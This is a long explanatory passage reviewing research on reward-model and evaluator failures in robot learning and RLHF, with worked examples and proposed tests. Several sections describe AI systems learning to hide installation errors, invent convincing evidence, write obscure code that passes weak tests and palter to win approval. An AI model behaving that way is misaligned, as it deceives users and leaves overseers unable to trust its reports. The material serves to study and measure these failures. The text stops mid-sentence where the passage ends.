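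In one video, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it on a table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high rewards as the lid approached the table. In another, a robot poured nuts from a cup and spilled some outside the plate, but the rewards from GVL and ReWind kept rising.

In both videos, the robot's overall movement resembled a successful attempt. In recordings of successes, later frames almost always show more progress, so a model can predict progress well from how far along the movement looks, without taking the bowl or the nuts into account. ReWind's altered demonstrations don't reproduce the collisions and spills that happen when a policy goes wrong. Dopamine's labels measure progress towards the goal, not how carefully the robot gets there. GPT-5's training data probably includes many accidents, but Tian and colleagues argue that the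 model has not learned how people would judge these robot mistakes.

A common test of robot reward models would miss this problem. It checks whether the predicted rewards rise in the same order as the frames of a successful recording. A model that only measured elapsed time would get a perfect score.

These three models learned mostly from successes and progress labels, not from people's comparisons, so the results show which outcomes are hard to judge from video but don't directly test rewards learned from comparisons. Other factors may also have contributed to the decline. If robots rarely succeed at tool use, many tool-use pairs contain two poor attempts, which are harder to rank than a success and a failure. Each total also includes the reward from every frame, so a long failure could outscore a short success.

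### What failure examples changed

Tian and colleagues then added examples of failures to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions made little difference, but adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking, placing and pushing, where typical failures include missing the object or grabbing the wrong one.

For pouring and tool use, accuracy improved by about 10% only when each video of a failed attempt came with frame-by-frame rewards. No human-labelled rewards like these existed, so the team had GVL score each pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that ranked the pair as the human evaluator had. The scores for the worse attempt then served as the example. In one video, a robot dropped a wiper partway through, and GVL lowered the reward at that moment only after it had been given such an example.

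The gains may be smaller on a new task. The failure descriptions given to GVL came from RoboArena evaluators' comments on the test tasks, so they included hints about what usually goes wrong there.

One objection is that the models lack sensory information rather than examples of failure, since cameras don't record force, touch or sound. Tian and colleagues reply that people judged the same behaviour accurately without that information. Their reply is convincing for spilled nuts, which are visible in the video, but less so for a peg that isn't fully seated. RoboArena's evaluators also ran the trials themselves, so they may have seen details that the cameras missed.

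### Which failures are hardest to see?

In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to decide from before-and-after images whether a step of a task had succeeded. They report detection rates for different types of failure.

| What happened | Share judged correctly |
|---|---|
| The step succeeded | 91% |
| Nothing changed | 96% |
| The robot missed its grasp or push | 89% |
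| The gripper didn't close | 86% |
| The robot handled the wrong object | 85% |
| The right object ended up in the wrong place or state | 61% |
| All failures | 76% |

The model missed 39% of placement failures, a far higher rate than for any other type of failure. In one example, it detected that a pot had moved to the burner on the right but missed that the pot was above the burner instead of below it.

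The figures combine four test sets, and most of the failures are artificial. Of the 2,293 examples, 1,000 come from a simulator and 1,000 from BridgeDataV2, a collection of real robot recordings. The team created the BridgeDataV2 failures from existing recordings, either by changing the instruction so that it no longer matched the images or by replacing the final image with the first one. Replacing the final image makes the two images identical, which helps explain the 96% detection rate when nothing changed.

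One of the other two sets has 153 examples, with failures that people staged by remote control. The other, UR5-Fail, has 140 examples from a robot acting on its own policy. The model's overall accuracy on UR5-Fail was 77%. GPT-4o, an older general model, did equally well without any training on robot failures.

A 39% false positive rate does the most damage early in training, when successes are rare. Suppose a policy succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts and puts the object in the wrong place in the other 95. A checker with Guardian's rates would accept about 5 successes and 37 failures, so almost nine in ten rewarded attempts would be failures. If the policy succeeded half the time, about three in ten would be.

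To find out why the model makes mistakes, Pacaud and colleagues had people check its written reasoning on 100 examples from each of three real-world test sets. In 68% to 93% of the wrong answers, the first error was a false description of the images rather than a wrong conclusion from a correct description. These shares are rough because, at the model's usual accuracy, each sample would contain only about 15 to 20 wrong answers. But they suggest that better reasoning alone would not fix most of the errors.

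### More cameras, joint sensors and touch

Using several camera views instead of one raised Guardian's accuracy on completed steps from 72% to 83% when the model received each image separately. When the team combined the images into a single grid, accuracy rose less, from 69% to 74%, probably because each view lost detail. Extra cameras may likewise help human evaluators less than expected if the labelling screen shows every view as a small thumbnail.

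The robot's own sensors are another possible source of information. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) tested how well they reveal false successes, which are failed attempts that the robot records as successful. Two simulated robot arms either passed a cube from one to the other or inserted a peg into a socket. Small random changes to the object's position, angle and friction made some attempts fail. Bedi kept 500 attempts per task that a crude automatic check had accepted. Almost half of these cube attempts and about a third of these peg attempts were false successes.

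One detector used the speeds of the arms' joints throughout the attempt. The other used the object's horizontal position, vertical position and visible area in the final camera image. Both learned from attempts with known outcomes, and Bedi tested them on 150 new attempts per task.

| Task | False successes caught from joint data | False successes caught from the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a cube | 97% | 99% |
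| Inserting a peg | 65% | 94% |

For the peg, the percentages correspond to 31 and 45 of 48 false successes. The joint detector also rejected 19% of real successes, compared with 1% for the camera detector.

The joint results are probably too optimistic. The simulator added no sensor noise, and the differences that revealed failures were often tiny. In the cube task, the average readings for successes and failures in the first part of the attempt differed by only about 0.1%, which a real robot's sensors could easily miss. The arms also followed a script that steered towards the peg's true position, so their movements contained clues that another policy might not provide.

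A program could pick out the object by its colour in a clean simulated image, and the detector had learned from correct labels. The 94% therefore shows that the image contained the information, but a person watching a short video might not notice it. The study also covers only two tasks and one random seed.

Bedi's results offer little support for touch sensing, since they show no measurable difference between a detector with force data and the joint detector. Force data might be more useful on a real robot, where noise hides small differences in joint speed and a badly seated peg may push back. Testing this would require comparing detectors with and without force data on the same real attempts.

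### Can reward models learn from failures?

Most robot recordings show successes, so developers have looked for easy ways to create examples of failure. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) kept the videos but changed the instructions. A recording of a robot putting a pepper in a pot can serve as a failed attempt to put the pepper on a shelf. The team also cut off successful recordings before the task was complete.

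The team used these examples, along with attempts from RoboArena, to train reward models and build a benchmark of 2,831 videos. A model has to score each video from 1 to 5, where 4 means the result misses only one minor requirement and 5 means it meets them all. A person checked every label in the benchmark.

None of the 22 models tested could reliably separate a 4 from a 5. The best, RoboReward 8B, was off by 0.67 levels on average. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69, but it had helped create and check the labels, which may have given it an advantage. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, was off by 0.91. These averages don't measure how often a model confused a 4 with a 5, because a few large errors can produce the same average as many small ones.

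To measure how much the artificial failures helped, Lee and colleagues trained a smaller model with and without them. Removing them raised the average error on the whole benchmark from 0.85 to 1.45 but barely changed the error on RoboArena's natural attempts (0.81 to 0.80). Both versions had already trained on natural failures from RoboArena, so the result suggests that artificial failures help a model little with the failures of real policies once it has seen some real ones. They may still help when no natural failures are available.

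*Robometer* tests comparisons more directly. Liang and colleagues trained versions of their reward model on different kinds of data, then had each version rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. The ranking score is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Training data | Ranking score | Correlation with elapsed time in successes |
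|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Progress labels and comparisons | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| The same, plus failed attempts | 0.64 | 0.94 |

Comparisons helped even without recordings of failures, and adding failures helped further. RoboReward's two models scored 0.47 and 0.50 on the same test. The last column barely changes, which confirms that a model can track progress closely in a successful attempt and still be poor at recognising failures. A program generated Robometer's comparisons from known outcomes, so the result shows that accurate comparisons are useful but leaves open whether people could provide them from the same videos.

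Robometer also detected failures better on some tasks than others. Its F1 score, which combines the share of failures it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.94 for moving a banana but 0.58 for folding a towel. A towel can be partly folded in many ways, so the boundary between success and failure may be less clear.

### Simulating physical failures

Changing a video's instruction or rewinding it cannot add a collision or a dropped object that wasn't in the original footage. In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) created such failures in a simulator. They shifted the grasp point so that the gripper closed on air, switched off collision avoidance, or rotated the hand so that it dropped the object it was carrying. The reward labels rise until the failure and then fall, which teaches the model not to keep adding reward just because the robot keeps moving.

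Removing all failures from the training data increased the average error from 0.081 to 0.131 on a scale from 0 to 1. With failures included, the error was 0.26 on real robot recordings, compared with 0.08 or less on each simulated set. Simulated failures may therefore help less on real recordings than the average suggests.

*RoboFailAtlas* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well reward models separate successes from failures in 124,354 simulated attempts by a policy at 85 tasks. About 70% of the attempts failed through the policy's own mistakes. The paper reports the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5.

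Four released reward models scored between 0.52 (RoboReward) and 0.75 (Robometer). Models that Zhao and colleagues trained on their own data scored above 0.99. The comparison favours the new models, because their training and test attempts came from the same 50 tasks. But a version trained on ten of those tasks still scored 0.97 on all 50. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from training on the same simulator, robot, camera views and typical policy failures, and less from training on each task.

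The ranking of the released models also depends on the measure. Robometer estimated progress less accurately than RoboReward, with an average error of 0.34 against 0.25, but separated successes from failures much better. Progress error is therefore a poor basis for choosing a reward model when near misses matter. Even a model with an AUC of 0.99 may do poorly on near misses if most failures in the test are obvious.

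### Results from training real robots

Lee et al. and Liang et al. also used their reward models to train real robots. The table gives success rates over 20 trials. Lee et al. used the larger RoboReward model, and Liang et al. used the smaller one.

| Task | Study | Before training | RoboReward | Other learned reward | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy monkey on a towel | Lee and colleagues | 5% | 50% | 10% (Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5) | 75% |
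| Open a drawer | Lee and colleagues | 10% | 80% | 45% (Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5) | 90% |
| Single-stage task | Liang and colleagues | 20% | 55% | 85% (Robometer) | – |
| Two-stage task | Liang and colleagues | 20% | 20% | 70% (Robometer) | – |

In the first two rows, rewards from a person watching each attempt worked best, but their lead over RoboReward is uncertain. On the monkey task, human rewards led to 15 successes and RoboReward to 10, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini led to only two, which is harder to explain by chance, and its benchmark error was also higher than RoboReward's. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policy trained on it.

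These results don't isolate the effect of near misses. Liang and colleagues attribute RoboReward's lower scores partly to high rewards for the wrong object, a mistake a person could have spotted in the video.

In two other real-robot tasks, Fang and colleagues added their model's reward to a task-completion signal. Success rose from 60% to 80% for stacking cups and from 40% to 70% for putting a ball in a basket. Each figure comes from only ten trials, so the gains are two and three extra successes. The completion signal also limited the harm from false positives, since the agent was still rewarded for finishing the task.

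More detailed feedback can help even when the success signal is accurate. Zhao and colleagues started with policies that succeeded 38% of the time on average in five of their simulated tasks. Training on the simulator's true success signal raised this to 41%, and a learned reward for progress and success raised it to 40%. When the learned reward also included penalties for specific types of failure, such as interacting with an object incorrectly, success reached 51%. The penalties may have helped because the agent could learn from them what had gone wrong, which it couldn't learn from a final success signal.

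### How to test with near misses

Developers can measure the problem before training by collecting near misses and testing the evaluators and the reward model on those alone. The starting policy will produce some near misses. If it rarely comes close to succeeding, a person can stage them, for example by leaving a peg a few millimetres short of its final position. Developers should determine the true outcome from information the evaluator cannot see, such as object positions in the simulator or a direct measurement of the peg.

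The evaluators then judge these attempts mixed with an equal number of real successes. They should see the same camera views, image size and clip length as in training. The important results are the share of near misses they accept and the share of successes they reject. Overall accuracy can hide the problem, because an evaluator who catches all of 90 obvious failures and none of 10 near misses still catches 90% of failures.

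If training will use comparisons, the test should too. Developers show the evaluator pairs of one near miss and one success, and count how often the evaluator prefers the success. A result close to 50% means the labels contain almost no information about the detail that matters. With 50 pairs, anything between about 36% and 64% is consistent with guessing. A result clearly below that range is worse, because an agent trained on those labels would learn to prefer the near miss.

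Agreement between evaluators is not enough to show that they are right, because two people watching the 2017 robot hand from the same angle could both have accepted the fake grasp.

If people do badly, developers can repeat the test with another camera, a larger image or depth cues like the white lines. The reward model needs the improved view too. Otherwise it receives correct labels for differences that don't appear in its images, and it can only treat those labels as noise or link them to something irrelevant. If people do well but the reward model does badly with the same images, it probably needs more near misses in its training data.

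If people can't tell success from failure in any available camera view, better labelling instructions won't help. In peg insertion, a depth gauge may solve the problem, but some tasks have no such measurement.

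## What if the evaluator cannot check the outcome?

A depth gauge can show whether a peg is fully seated, but evaluators have no instrument for checking some outcomes when they label them. An assistant may do part of its work on a server that the user never sees. The results of its advice may not be known for weeks, or a proper check of its answer may take an hour when the evaluator has three minutes. Evaluators can still label these cases, but their labels record what they believe happened. Most of the evidence comes from language models, whose answers are often easy to read and hard to verify.

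### Judging by belief

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an evaluator who sees only a partial record of each attempt, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and compares attempts by the total reward expected under that belief. The standard method ignores the belief and, given enough labels, learns this expected total reward, called the apparent return.

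For example, suppose an assistant has to install a program, and the evaluator reads only the log. A working installation is worth 6 and doing nothing is worth 0. An ordinary attempt works half the time. A failed attempt is worth −5 if the log shows the error, and −7 if the assistant has hidden it, because the user then discovers the problem too late. The assistant can avoid errors by checking for conflicts first, but this takes time, which the log shows, and reduces the value by 4. A successful installation always prints a confirmation. When the log is empty, the evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant never tried and a 10% chance that it hid a failure, so the evaluator values an empty log at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−7) = −0.7.

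| What the assistant does | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Checks for conflicts, then installs | 2 | 2 |
| Installs normally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −0.7 |
| Installs and hides any error | −0.5 | 2.65 |

Hiding errors looks best to the evaluator even though it is the worst option. Half of these attempts succeed and look worth 6, and the other half leave an empty log that looks worth −0.7. An agent trained on these labels would learn to hide errors instead of avoiding them. It would stop only if the evaluator became suspicious enough to put the chance of a hidden failure above about 29%. Lang and colleagues simulated a similar installation task, and the agent switched between hiding errors and showing them at exactly the level of suspicion their formula predicts.

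They define two kinds of failure by comparing a policy with a reference policy, here the truly best one. Overestimation is the amount by which an attempt's apparent return exceeds its true return, and underestimation is the amount by which the apparent return falls below the true return. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation and its apparent return are both higher than the reference policy's. In the example, hiding errors raises average overestimation from 0 to 3.15 and the apparent return from 2 to 2.65.

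A policy shows overjustification if it reduces the evaluator's average underestimation but lowers the true return. Suppose another installer always works and prints nothing. The result is worth 6, but an evaluator who sees the empty log thinks there is only a 20% chance that anything was installed, and so values it at 1.2. Printing a long report wastes the reader's time, which lowers the true return to 5, but it also raises the apparent return to 5, so the agent learns to print the report. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting recounting last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

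Their main theorem concerns a policy that is best by apparent return but not by true return. Compared with a policy that is truly best but does not look best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. On average,

apparent return = true return + overestimation − underestimation

The learned policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return, so overestimation must have risen or underestimation must have fallen.

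The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same record, that labels are unlimited, and that evaluators follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to their beliefs. Real people are less consistent than this, and Lang and colleagues do not expect the inconsistency to help. Their analysis also excludes agents that report on their own work, as language models constantly do. The theorem does not quantify how much true reward the agent loses, so a small gap between evaluators' beliefs and the facts may do little harm.

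### Can a model of the evaluator's beliefs help?

If developers knew what the evaluator believed, they could try to work backwards from the labels to the true reward. In the installation example, the labels show that an empty log looks worth −0.7. Knowing the evaluator's 90% and 10% then gives one equation:

0.9 × (value of doing nothing) + 0.1 × (value of a hidden failure) = −0.7

The true values, 0 and −7, satisfy this constraint, but so do −1 and 2, which would make hidden failures desirable. More labels on the same logs cannot rule out the second pair. Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for what the labels leave undetermined. They prove that the labels determine the return, up to an additive constant, exactly when there is no ambiguity.

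In tests with a simulated evaluator in four settings, the standard method never found the best policy, while a method that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. The paper attributes one of those successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained in that setting. It also shows that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned return.

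Nobody forms a belief about every possible sequence of events, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a belief as a list of features and how strongly the evaluator thinks each is present. When people praised the simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object, a system that knew what they believed could have credited grasping instead of the hand's actual position. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about different records cover every combination of features that can occur.

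Developers can't write down a person's full list of features. Lang and Forré show that a richer list can be used instead if a linear formula can translate it into the person's own. They suggest building the richer list from a large pretrained model, but no experiment has tested this yet.

### Three minutes for a long passage

Evaluators can also lack time rather than information. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Several people had established the correct answer without a time limit. In the other, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for the problem (34 on average).

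The team recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language. The readers could consult the passage and had three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

For questions, the team used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so the team used two simple tests instead. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The test results correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts and 0.49 between true correctness and people's verdicts.

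| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Their effort did not drop. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

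The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its structure made the mistake easier to see.

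As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. The models answered correctly more often, people's approval rose only slightly or fell, and their acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than with the flawed reward. Because the training procedure was the same, this is good evidence that the flawed reward caused most of the effect.

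### Was the set-up realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later disputed the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the reward models for the question task never received the passage, so these models could score how an argument sounded but could not check it. The model in training saw only the first few hundred tokens of each passage. GPT-4o judged that between 86% and 88% of these shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question.

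Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed near 50%. When they went back to omitting or shortening passages but kept their other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance, so access to the passage explains most of the gain. Even then, accuracy did not fall as the learned reward rose, so the original decline also depended on something else, perhaps the older model.

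Wen's team replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They explained that they had withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text, and they point out that training software often shortens inputs. The critics object that the paper mentioned neither choice and presented the set-up as ordinary practice.

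The experiment is weak evidence about typical RLHF, where developers would normally give a reward model the text it needs. It is better evidence about tasks in which the evaluator cannot check the answer, since a reward model without the passage is an extreme case of that. The shortened passages can't have made learning impossible, because accuracy rose when Wen's team trained on the correct answers, presumably with the same passages.

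The critics did not repeat the human study or the test with the task-specific reward. They found that about a third of the programming problems were cut short and that a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result, so that result is the stronger half of the study.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) supports the claim that arguments can sway people even when training has not made the arguments more persuasive. In its experiment, people judged answers, half of which were correct. They accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was especially high when the explanation argued only for the answer, and lowest when it gave both merits and faults. Showing evaluators the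 case against an answer may therefore be an easy way to improve their judgements when they have no time to check the answer.

### Advice whose results come later

An evaluator who isn't rushed may still be unable to check advice because its outcome hasn't happened yet. A shopper can rate a conversation with a chatbot immediately, but learns only after buying a television whether it has the promised resolution. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that immediate ratings depend on the user's forecast of the outcome, which the chatbot can influence. Training on these ratings then rewards the chatbot for raising expectations.

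One proposal is to collect feedback after a simulated outcome. The user decides what to buy, a language model simulates what happens next, and the evaluator then compares the conversations. The simulator is not given what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot cannot improve the simulated outcome by making false claims. It can still benefit from the simulator's errors, for instance if the simulated outcomes are too favorable for one kind of product.

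In the main test, a chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, while the user had to ask about them. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, and scored less if the user paid more than necessary. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A large language model served as the evaluator during training. The team then recruited 200 people to use the trained chatbots in ten shopping scenarios.

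| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they learned the outcome, so developers relying on immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer either. But users of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback would, on average, have been better off buying nothing. Their first ratings did not correlate significantly with the true value of their decisions, whereas first ratings of the other chatbot clearly did.

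The result is persuasive for this task, but the outcome was unusually easy to simulate because a product either had the required feature or did not. The effects of medical or career advice unfold in stages and depend on many other factors, and the team acknowledges that such cases need more adaptive simulations. People took part only in the final test, so the study does not show how well human evaluators would use simulated outcomes as training labels.

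*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined how the chatbot's language changed in the same marketplace. Before RLHF, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true, led to similarly bad decisions. After RLHF, paltering became more harmful and vague wording less harmful. An evaluator who verifies each sentence separately would not catch skillful paltering, because each statement is true.

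### Which language tasks do reward models judge well?

Language tasks differ in how much an evaluator can see at a glance, and reward models' scores also differ across these tasks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, a model must score the one correct answer to each prompt above three incorrect ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The table gives the best and median scores among the 21 leading models the paper lists.

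| Domain | What the reward model has to recognise | Best | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | an answer that stays on topic | 98.4 | 94.2 |
| Safety | when to comply with a request and when to refuse | 96.9 | 92.2 |
| Ties | that several answers are equally right | 90.6 | 81.1 |
| Factuality | an answer without invented or false claims | 87.2 | 76.2 |
| Mathematics | the correct solution | 89.8 | 70.5 |
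| Precise instructions | an answer that obeys an exact rule | 66.3 | 45.0 |

(Ties has its own scoring rule, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others.)

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger general models have appeared since, so the best scores have probably risen. But the domains fall in the same order in 2026 results for smaller models. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) lists five released reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that scored 47 to 85 on Focus and 24 to 36 on precise instructions. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained with one method, scored 69.1 on Focus and 21.2 on precise instructions, which is slightly worse than guessing.

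Reward models are weakest in a domain where the outcome is, in principle, easy to check. A typical rule in this domain is to answer without using the letter u, which a short program can verify perfectly. A reward model scores the text as a whole, and a single forbidden letter hardly changes that score. People reading quickly would probably miss the letter too.

Some of the differences come from how Malik and colleagues made the wrong answers. For Focus, a language model altered the prompts so that the wrong answers missed the point, which may make them easy to spot. For Factuality, they kept an answer only if two language models agreed on whether it was accurate. This filter removed many of the hardest claims to check, so reward models may do worse on facts in practice than in the table.

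*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared several rewards designed for factuality and found that they credited length, format or brevity instead of the accuracy that benchmarks measure. One reward rose with the number of filler claims in an answer. Another looked up Wikipedia pages by title, so it failed on ordinary questions, which have no title to look up. The rewards also gave conflicting scores to the same answers.

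A reward model can score high on a benchmark and still give poor results when used for training. When Malik and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, the average results had a 0.87 correlation with benchmark scores. But when they trained a language model with 17 of the reward models, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good results. Reward models built on a different base model from the language model being trained did much worse, even with high scores. The benchmark is therefore more useful for finding out what a reward model can judge than for predicting how well training will work.

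Human feedback suits tasks where evaluators can quickly read everything they need to judge the output. People can compare the tone of two letters, check a summary against a short text, or see whether an answer lists five ideas as requested. Their feedback can still reward the wrong thing, since people tend to like answers that flatter them and training can amplify this. But when the task is to summarise a whole book, an evaluator who hasn't read the book can judge only how well the summary reads.

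Much work in mathematics and programming is slow for people to judge but quick for a program to check, and developers now often train on automatic checks instead of a reward model. A program can compare the final answer with a known one or run the code on tests. It applies the same standard every time, and a confident argument doesn't affect the result. Improvement after such training doesn't always show that the checks were accurate, because some models also improve with incorrect rewards.

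An automatic check catches only the errors it tests for. In Wen's programming experiment, two simple automatic tests stood in for people, and training on them produced programs that passed easy tests and failed the rest. Checking the final answer doesn't improve the explanation either. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on correct answers to the reading questions, its arguments remained unconvincing and many evaluators answered that they were unsure. Developers who want clear explanations as well as correct answers may need human feedback for the explanations.

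### How often are evaluators wrong at the time limit?

Developers can measure this problem before training by comparing quick judgments with careful ones. They collect answers from the starting policy and have several qualified people establish which are correct, with no time limit and all the relevant information. Other evaluators then judge the same answers under the time limit, instructions and information planned for the real labelling.

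As in the test with near misses, developers should count accepted wrong answers and rejected correct ones separately, and use pairs of answers if training will use comparisons. At three minutes each, the quick judgments of 200 wrong and 200 correct answers take 20 hours. If evaluators accept 41% of the wrong answers, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. If they also accept 80% of the correct ones, about a third of all accepted answers are wrong. That share rises to 45% if they accept 65% of the wrong answers.

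Repeating part of the test with ten times the time limit helps identify the cause. If errors fall sharply, evaluators need more time, even if this means fewer labels. If errors stay high, evaluators lack either information or expertise. If an assistant works out of sight, developers can show some evaluators the full log and see whether their preferences change. If it gives advice, developers can ask a small group to rate the advice again once the outcome is known. This can reveal a drop like the one from 3.74 to 2.65 in the shopping study.

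High accuracy on held-out labels cannot replace this comparison. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on increasingly corrupted labels. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the strength of the reward signal but barely changed the usual measure, pairwise accuracy. Asking evaluators to confirm their own choices may not help much either, since people missed 91% of the swaps when Wu secretly switched their preferences between two texts.

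Developers also need to repeat the test during training, with new answers from the current policy. In Wen's programming task, the same evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% because training had changed the programs. Where careful answers are too expensive, developers can plant known mistakes in good answers and count how many of those mistakes evaluators catch, but training may produce different kinds of mistakes. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a deliberately sabotaged model, but it did little better than chance on their own model's wrong programs.

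## Why can an accurate reward model still teach the wrong behaviour?

The usual accuracy test for a reward model measures how often it scores a success above a failure. Training instead makes a behaviour more common when it scores higher than the behaviour it replaces, whether or not it is a success. Early in training, most attempts are often obvious failures with very low scores, so a near miss can spread without ever outscoring a success. A task is therefore at risk if it has a common near miss that scores well.

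### Opening the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with a simulated robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The simulator recorded these distances, so the results did not depend on any reward model's scores.

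The team started with a policy that had learned only by copying demonstrations, then trained it on 5,040 attempts per run. The reward was the probability of success that Robometer, the reward model built by Liang and colleagues, estimated from eight video frames. For comparison, they trained the same starting policy with a reward based on how far the middle drawer actually opened. They also tried the reward model RoboReward, and Robometer's published training recipe, which adds up progress estimates and stops when the model detects success. The table shows changes in percentage points over 512 test attempts, from the starting 17.2% successes and 14.1% wrong-drawer failures.

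| Reward | Runs | Change in successes | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last figure could easily be due to chance, so training on true completion raised only success. A developer who tracked only the success rate under Robometer would have seen steady improvement. The result held for every cutoff from 5 to 40 mm, so it doesn't depend on the choice of 20 mm.

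When training started from a second policy, which had already trained on learned rewards, the extra wrong-drawer failures mostly replaced attempts that had achieved little. The team compared each test attempt before and after training with Robometer. Over five runs, 302 attempts that had failed in other ways became successes, and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Changes between success and wrong-drawer failure almost cancelled out, with 45 in one direction and 50 in the other.

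The team then ran policies from the first starting point on a real robot arm, without further training. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials, compared with 10.0% after training on true completion and 24.2% after training on Robometer's reward. The gap between the two rewards could plausibly be from 4 to 25 percentage points, but it appeared in all three Robometer policies, which each opened the wrong drawer 9 to 11 times in 40 trials, compared with 3 to 5 times for the completion policies. Success also rose under both rewards, though 120 trials are too few to be sure of either increase.

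### How the accuracy score hid the problem

Robometer would have passed an ordinary accuracy test. Its AUC (area under the ROC curve), the chance that it scores a random success above a random failure, was 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts. It was only 0.539, barely better than guessing, when successes were compared with wrong-drawer failures, and 0.914 when compared with all other failures.

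The overall figure is an average of the other two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind. The starting policy produced 72 wrong-drawer failures and 352 others, so

AUC = (72 × 0.539 + 352 × 0.914) / 424 = 0.850

Even if every wrong-drawer failure had outscored every success, the overall AUC would still have been about 0.76. With the second starting policy and the policies trained from it, Robometer scored wrong-drawer failures above successes more often than not (an AUC of 0.372), but the overall AUC was still 0.813.

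The team scored the same videos again with different instructions to test whether Robometer's scores depended on which drawer the instruction named. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, average scores fell below 0.02. When it was to open the top drawer, videos of the robot opening the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, and videos of it opening the top one averaged 0.60. The scores evidently reflected the kind of task the instruction described, but not which drawer it named.

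### How training changes each outcome's share

A short calculation explains why both outcomes grew. The penalty that keeps a policy near its starting point is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(τ) / π₀(τ)) over the new policy's attempts. Here π(τ) is the new policy's probability of producing attempt τ, and π₀(τ) is the starting policy's. Training then maximises

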